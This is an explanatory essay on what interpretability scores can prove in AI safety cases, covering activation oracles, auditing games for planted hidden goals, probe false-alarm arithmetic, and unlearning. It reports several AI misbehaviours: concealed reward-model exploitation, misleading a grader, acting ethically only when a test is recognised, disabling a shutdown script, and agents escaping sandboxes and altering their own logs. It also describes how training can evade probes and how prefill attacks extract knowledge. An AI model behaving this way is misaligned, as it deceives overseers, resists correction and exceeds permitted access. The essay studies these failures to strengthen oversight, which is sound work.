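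NLA training may have a related gap. If a hidden goal changes every activation in the same way, that change is part of the average activation. The reconstructor can add it back without using the text, so mentioning the goal doesn't raise the FVE. Training rewards the verbaliser for reporting a goal only when the goal's effect on the activations varies from one token to the next.

An oracle's stated confidence does not help spot such failures. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples per method. The AUC below measures how well each confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones.

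| Source of the confidence score | Right answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probabilities of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

One oracle reported 100% confidence almost every time. The oracles did far better when choosing from a list of 20 words than when writing their own answers, because they often wrote a generic word such as "secret" even when they gave the real secret a higher probability than the other 19 words. Someone looking for an unknown goal has no such list, so Torrielli and colleagues suggest sampling several answers and checking the most consistent ones by hand.

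*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) introduces AObench, a set of tests for oracles that also penalises vague answers and invented details. Vagueness needs its own score because checking only for errors would not penalise an answer general enough to fit any text. AObench is also designed to avoid questions that an oracle could answer by reconstructing the text.

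Bauer and colleagues also improved the training questions by having another model split a written chain of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausible to answer from its activations. This change raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

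Their results also show that a test can easily underrate an oracle. On yes-or-no questions about whether a model was flattering the user, one oracle answered "no" to almost everything and was right half the time, no better than guessing. Yet its AUC was 0.83, because it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct. On questions about why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the same oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given one activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. Only the second score was higher than that of a model that had read the full text.

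### Finding a planted goal

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and investigators who don't know the goal try to find it. The correct answer is about the model's internals, and the investigators have to decide for themselves what to ask.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that another team had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. That team first trained it on made-up documents describing 52 such flaws, including a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if its report showed that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws.

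According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA also helped agents that could search all of the training data, but not those that could search only the first-stage data, because a search for "reward model" brought up the made-up documents almost immediately.

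This is an advantage over the other tools, but the test favoured the NLA in several ways. Both of its halves started as copies of the suspect model, so they had effectively been trained on the made-up documents too. When the verbaliser mentioned known flaws in reward models, it may have been drawing on that training instead of the activations, as Li and colleagues' reader did when it had information the studied model lacked. This hardly matters for winning, because a copy of the suspect that reveals the secret is useful wherever the secret comes from. But it weakens the claim that the goal was present in the suspect's activations at that moment. Giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing a chocolate recipe would help to settle this. If it still mentioned reward models, the idea probably came from its training.

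The team also knew which layer to train the NLA at, because earlier research had found a feature for flaws in reward models there. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned some of the model's quirks but not reward models. Investigators of a new model would have no such guide and would have to train NLAs at several layers.

Even with these advantages, at least 85% of the audits missed a goal that was certainly there. Repeating an audit can help. If each audit had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of 20 audits would find the goal 94% of the time. But somebody would then have to recognise the right report among as many as 19 wrong ones.

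Goals that arise by accident in training may be harder to find than the planted one, which came with documents describing it in plain English. Both the suspect and the verbaliser had learned that description. A model that slowly develops a bad habit from its rewards may never have been trained on a description of it. Karvonen and colleagues give a similar warning about oracles, because their test models had each learned one narrow behaviour, while ordinary training changes a model in many ways at once. Anthropic calls its own game a "toy model of misalignment".

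A little evidence comes from behaviour that nobody planted. The best example is the unexpected replies in Russian, because the team found the faulty training data, but the cause was a data error, not a hidden goal. A case closer to a hidden goal involved Claude Mythos Preview, which used a macro after being told not to and then set a variable stating that it hadn't. The NLA described this as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task. But the false statement was visible in the output, and a verbaliser that detected it could have inferred the motive from it, as a person would.

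A harder game would be more like the real problem. Researchers could instil a goal through rewards alone, with no documents describing it, and not tell the investigators which layer to read. They should also include some models with no hidden goal, to measure how often the tool leads investigators to report one that isn't there.

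## What can each kind of score support in a safety argument?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The table lists four claims in a safety case that interpretability results might support, the score that is relevant to each, and the score that people tend to offer instead.

| Claim | Score that bears on it | What else has to be true | Score often offered instead |
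|---|---|---|---|
| This monitor catches bad behaviour | Share of bad acts it catches and of harmless acts it flags, by an independent answer key about the acts | The monitor runs wherever the model does, and still works after further training | Agreement with another monitor, or accuracy on a test set that is half bad acts |
| This model has no hidden deceptive mechanism | How often the same search finds planted mechanisms | Real mechanisms are no harder to find than planted ones | Reconstruction scores, or a clean record on behavioural tests |
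| This dangerous knowledge is gone | How much of it retraining and interventions bring back, compared with a model that never had it | Future attacks will be no better than the ones in the test | Wrong answers to ordinary questions |
| This incident had this cause | Whether removing the supposed cause prevents the behaviour, and removing other things doesn't | The replay reproduces the conditions of the incident | How well the story fits the transcript |

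### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a model takes a million actions, and 1 in 10,000 is bad. A probe reads the model's activations during each action. It catches 95% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are real, or 0.94%. In general,

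share of flags that are real = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of actions that are bad, d the share of bad actions the probe catches, and f the share of harmless actions it flags. Catching every bad action would raise the result only to 0.99%. For half of the flags to be real, the probe would have to flag no more than about one harmless action in 10,500.

The same probe would look excellent on a test set of 1,000 bad actions and 1,000 harmless ones. It would flag 950 of the bad actions and 10 of the harmless ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct. That share is higher only because bad actions are 5,000 times as common in this test set.

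Agreement with the model's outputs doesn't appear in the formula, and a useless tool can score higher on it than a good one. Suppose that after each action, somebody asks the model whether it did anything wrong, and it always answers no. A tool that also always answers no agrees with the model 100% of the time and catches nothing. A perfect detector agrees 99.99% of the time, and the probe 99.0%.

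An explanation of how the model chooses its actions has a similar limitation. Even if it reproduced all million actions exactly, nobody could tell from that which 100 were bad. Someone has to judge the actions by a standard from outside the model.

A probe with this many false alarms can still be useful if sorting through them takes few resources. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which activation probes are the first layer, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

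Suppose the reviewer in such a system keeps 90% of the real flags and clears 99% of the false ones. About 86 real flags and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. But the harmless actions that fool the probe may also fool the reviewer, for example because they involve legitimate security work. If the reviewer clears only 80% of the false flags, 2,000 of them remain and just 4% of the remaining flags are real. Developers therefore need to test the layers together, since multiplying their separate scores assumes that they make unrelated mistakes.

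### Where the monitor's numbers come from

The example assumed that somebody knows which actions are bad. Reviewers can estimate false alarms fairly easily by checking a sample of the flags, but misses are much harder to count. With only five bad actions among 989,906 unflagged ones, reviewers picking at random would have to check about 200,000 for each miss they found.

Developers can instead measure detection on bad actions they already know about. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also audits current traffic and asks people to try to defeat the monitors. Known incidents provide an independent answer key, but the resulting detection rate holds only for bad actions that resemble them.

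Another monitor's judgments are a less reliable standard to score a tool against. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude rated the safety of each conversation after responding. Scoring these ratings poses the same problem as scoring an interpretability tool, though self-assessment isn't one. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

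These figures measure agreement between two monitors. Suppose the classifier finds only 80 of every 100 harmful conversations, and all of its flags are right. Self-assessment would then catch between 62 and 82 of the 100, depending on how many of the classifier's 20 misses it catches. The gap could matter in practice, because self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. If the classifier missed such cases, the score would count self-assessment's correct flags as false alarms.

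A safety argument that relies on a monitor also requires the monitor to be running. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims that outside evaluators should test at AI companies. The first three are that monitors cover every internal use of the models, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. A detection rate is evidence only about the second claim.

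In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the initial activity more than a day before the breach. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that this system wasn't running at the time. Its detection rate for this incident was therefore zero, however well it would have done on a test.

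Further training can also make the numbers out of date. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives the example of a probe that finds a concept in the direction [0.8, 0, 0.35]. If developers penalise activations in this direction, but the model earns more reward when it uses the concept, training will tend to move the concept to a direction the probe doesn't detect. The number of flags would fall, and the behaviour would seem to have stopped. Developers therefore need to measure both rates again on the model they deploy, using bad actions that weren't used in its training.

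### Can a search show that nothing is hidden?

The claim that a model has no hidden deceptive mechanism covers everything in the model, including the parts that nobody understands. A high reconstruction score does not establish this claim. The score measures how much of an activation an explanation leaves out, but an explanation can score well and still miss nearly everything of interest, as Korznikov and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders.

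A better score is the share of planted mechanisms that the search finds. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the search then finds nothing. If the search never reports a goal that isn't there, the remaining chance is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

where p is the chance before the search and d the share of hidden goals it finds. With d = 13%, about the success rate of Anthropic's plain-language readings in the auditing game, the chance falls only from 10% to 8.8%. With d = 90%, it falls to 1.1%. A failed search can therefore be strong evidence, but only for a method with a much better record than the current ones have.

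Even a good record on planted goals might not carry over to real ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, raises this doubt about an earlier auditing game, in which some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search for suspicious documents.

A clean record on behavioural tests may also reflect a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. Before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. According to Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

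This causal-effect score was strong evidence against taking the 0% at face value. A rate that stayed at zero would have been weaker evidence in the model's favour, because the researchers might have subtracted the wrong direction or too little of the right one. The 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in normal use.

Google DeepMind also raises the possibility that the direction contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal, but doesn't think this happened. One way to check would be to subtract the same direction on tasks the model has no reason to think are tests. If misbehaviour rose there too, the direction would be suspect.

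Neel Nanda, who runs that team, sees no realistic world in which people understand enough of a model to give "robust guarantees" of safety, according to a July 2025 conversation quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarizes a more modest hope of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques. This would be valuable in a monitor, which may get many chances to notice a plan, but it would not rule out a deceptive goal among the other 10% of concepts.

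A developer could defend the narrower claim that this kind of search finds a certain share of planted goals of certain types, and found none in this model. Readers could then judge how much the planted goals resemble the ones they fear.

### Is the knowledge gone?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that it is very hard to stop models from knowing or divulging dangerous information. Developers can add filters, but there are a huge number of possible *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around the safeguards), and developers can discover one only by trying it. Amodei hopes that looking inside models will let developers block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge the models have.

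Such an inventory would be direct evidence that the knowledge is gone. Without one, developers have to argue from failed attempts to extract it. Failure to extract it with ordinary questions is weak evidence, because unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it.

The attempts can include methods that don't use the model's internals. In a *prefill attack*, researchers write the first few words of the model's answer and let the model continue. Google DeepMind reports that these attacks were the best available way to get secret knowledge out of models. A developer who tried only probes and activation patching would therefore have skipped one of the strongest tests.

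Retraining tests also need a baseline. Suppose an unlearned model's accuracy on four-choice questions rises from 25% to 60% after retraining on other facts about the subject. If a model that never learned the subject rises only from 25% to 30% after the same retraining, most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the unlearned model. If both models reach only 30%, retraining revealed no remaining knowledge, although a better attack still might.

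How much this remaining doubt matters depends on who can change the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain them, so the claim has to hold against attacks that nobody has invented yet. A company that keeps the weights private and secure needs only the weaker claim that users can't extract the knowledge with prompts. In either case, the claim is easier to check if the developer lists the attacks and the amount of retraining that the model withstood.

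### What caused this incident?

Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving maths problems in a terminal and was told in its instructions that it would shut down after it requested the next problem. It had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, even when told in the prompt to allow the shutdown.

In its written reasoning, the model seemed confused about how to follow two conflicting instructions, since it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

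Changing the prompt tested the supposed cause directly, without access to activations, and gave good evidence that the conflict mattered. But a model with some tendency to preserve itself might also obey a sufficiently clear order. A further test could keep the conflict and remove the shutdown, for instance by making the script close a log file instead. If the model disabled that script just as often, self-preservation would not be needed to explain the behavior.

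The finding also might not apply to other models. In follow-up work that Google DeepMind mentions, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

The Hugging Face investigation had less evidence to draw on. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Henry reports that their evidence was a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report.

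The transcripts were not fully reliable. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their own records, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful alterations. The alterations it found were all small, but METR could not rule out better ones it had missed. An explanation could therefore fit the transcripts well and still be wrong about what happened.

The investigators also could not rerun the incident, because neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could query the main model involved. They therefore could not compute a causal-effect score, with or without interpretability tools. A developer who wants to explain incidents has to keep the exact model, its prompts and the surrounding software, and preferably the activations.

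If the model is available, readings of its activations can suggest causes that don't appear in the transcript, and investigators can test those causes by replaying the incident with one thing changed. They first need to check how often unchanged replays reproduce the behaviour. If it appears in only 2 of 100, its absence from ten replays without the supposed cause is almost no evidence for that cause, since ten unchanged replays would also miss it about 82% of the time.

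### Should researchers score usefulness instead?

The scores in the second column of the first table are hard to obtain, and a Google DeepMind team argues that much interpretability research has optimised for something easier. The team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from acting differently during tests, and then choosing a *proxy task*. A proxy task can be measured on current models and tracks progress towards the goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

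The team came to this view partly through its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It measured progress by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. It now thinks relying on this measure slowed it down, because nobody could tell from an imperfect reconstruction score what the autoencoders could do.

A test on a practical task was more informative. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. They trained probes on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks not used in training. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

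They expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to do best on the unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. The opposite happened:

- An ordinary linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar test.
- A probe that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse and could not even fit the training data.
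- With about 20 features, a probe could fit the training data and did well on similar examples, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.
- Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

They also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered performance by only 0.0018 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar test, or 0.039 with the further-trained autoencoder. With a loss of 0.048, the probe ranks about one pair of prompts in 20 wrongly, instead of one in 1,000. The reconstructions therefore preserved almost everything the probe needed on familiar prompts but lost much more of it on new ones, which a monitor most needs to handle.

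Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. They had learned from an autoencoder feature for question marks that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so they removed this and similar clues before training the final probes. Without that help, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks. They are also no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task.

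Other researchers had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to standard probes gave no consistent improvement. Simple methods were also about as good as autoencoders at finding accidental patterns in the data. The same team's *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

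Autoencoders may still be useful for safety despite these results. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Harmful intent is a known concept, and anyone with labelled examples can train a probe for it directly, but a search for hidden goals has no such labels. Google DeepMind also still considers autoencoders a powerful tool for discovery.

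### Is usefulness enough?

Critics of the pragmatic approach object that a useful tool may not provide any understanding, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights. Google DeepMind readily accepts that steering Sonnet 4.5 is a real example of success with little understanding. It worked better than the alternatives, although the researchers had a very incomplete picture of what was happening in the model.

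A method that worked before may fail when conditions change. For example, a direction that suppresses evaluation awareness in one model may not do so in its successor, and we can't tell from the earlier success when it will stop working. A correct account of how models recognise tests might let us predict this.

In a related warning about its own method, Google DeepMind says that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Its remedy is to keep looking for ways a proxy task could differ from the real goal, and to replace the task when it no longer tracks that goal.

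Tools that use a model's internals take more resources than prompts, and a new one will often do worse than a simple baseline at first. If researchers stop working on a tool because of poor early results, they may abandon ideas that would have led to understanding later. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo argues that planning for impact steers people away from the most important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Ngo wants more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence.

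The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and can't rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering would succeed with more time. But it thinks too many people already prefer such work, and that reverse-engineering should also be judged by its results on tasks.

The two sides disagree less about measurement than this suggests, because the team counts testing a prediction about the model's internals as a proxy task. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make it comply with harmful requests. Measuring whether it does gives a causal-effect score, which tests understanding as well as usefulness.

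The choice between the two approaches also depends on the safety claim. A monitor's only purpose is to catch bad actions, so success on a realistic task is direct evidence that it works, whether or not anyone understands the probe. The claim that nothing is hidden in the model concerns mechanisms that existing tasks may not exercise, so neither success on many proxy tasks nor a detailed but incomplete explanation would establish it.

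### Standards for evidence

Lee and colleagues propose that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim helps people repair a known fault because they can test whether they have found its source. A reproducible claim holds on new kinds of input, so it can reveal faulty reasoning behind a plausible answer. A predictive claim identifies inputs on which the model will fail, before anyone sees it fail.

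Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's gender, which would not. Both explanations pass every test on that data. The researchers need sentences about female doctors and male nurses to tell which explanation is right.

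According to Lee and colleagues, many current causal claims fall short of these standards. Interventions on a feature often change several behaviours at once, or work on one prompt and fail on a similar one. Sometimes several different features appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. In one case, a refusal feature found by an autoencoder trained on chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. A monitor built on such a feature would have a gap in coverage that could not be detected from scores on chat data.

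Barez and colleagues propose a single framework for evaluating mechanistic claims along five dimensions. They also describe several ways relying on such claims could backfire. Partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence, tools can fail in deployment, and attackers can exploit what researchers learn. Time spent on interpretability also leaves less for other safety work. False confidence is the most relevant of these risks to a safety case, because a detailed explanation can make a weak argument more persuasive without adding evidence for its conclusion.

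### What developers rely on now

AI companies already use interpretability in safety assessments, mostly to support particular findings. The causal-effect score from the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 corrected a misleading behavioural test. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their plain-language readings with independent methods and tested the tool itself in an auditing game. The share of variance the readings explained would not have been enough to justify relying on them.

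Anthropic expects to need more of this evidence. Its interpretability team shifted towards near-term safety work, as Lindsey announced in December 2026, partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors that read activations become more valuable, even with their present error rates.

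The other main reason was the growing number of incidents to explain. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey notes that investigations of such cases often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which parts of the context drove its decisions. Investigators can use interpretability tools to find possible answers to both questions, and can check some of those answers by replaying the incident.

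Monitors that read activations already run on Anthropic's production systems, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with "poorly understood" efficacy and limits, and warns that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. A safety case that relies on one of them therefore needs measurements on the current model and a second safeguard that doesn't fail for the same reasons.
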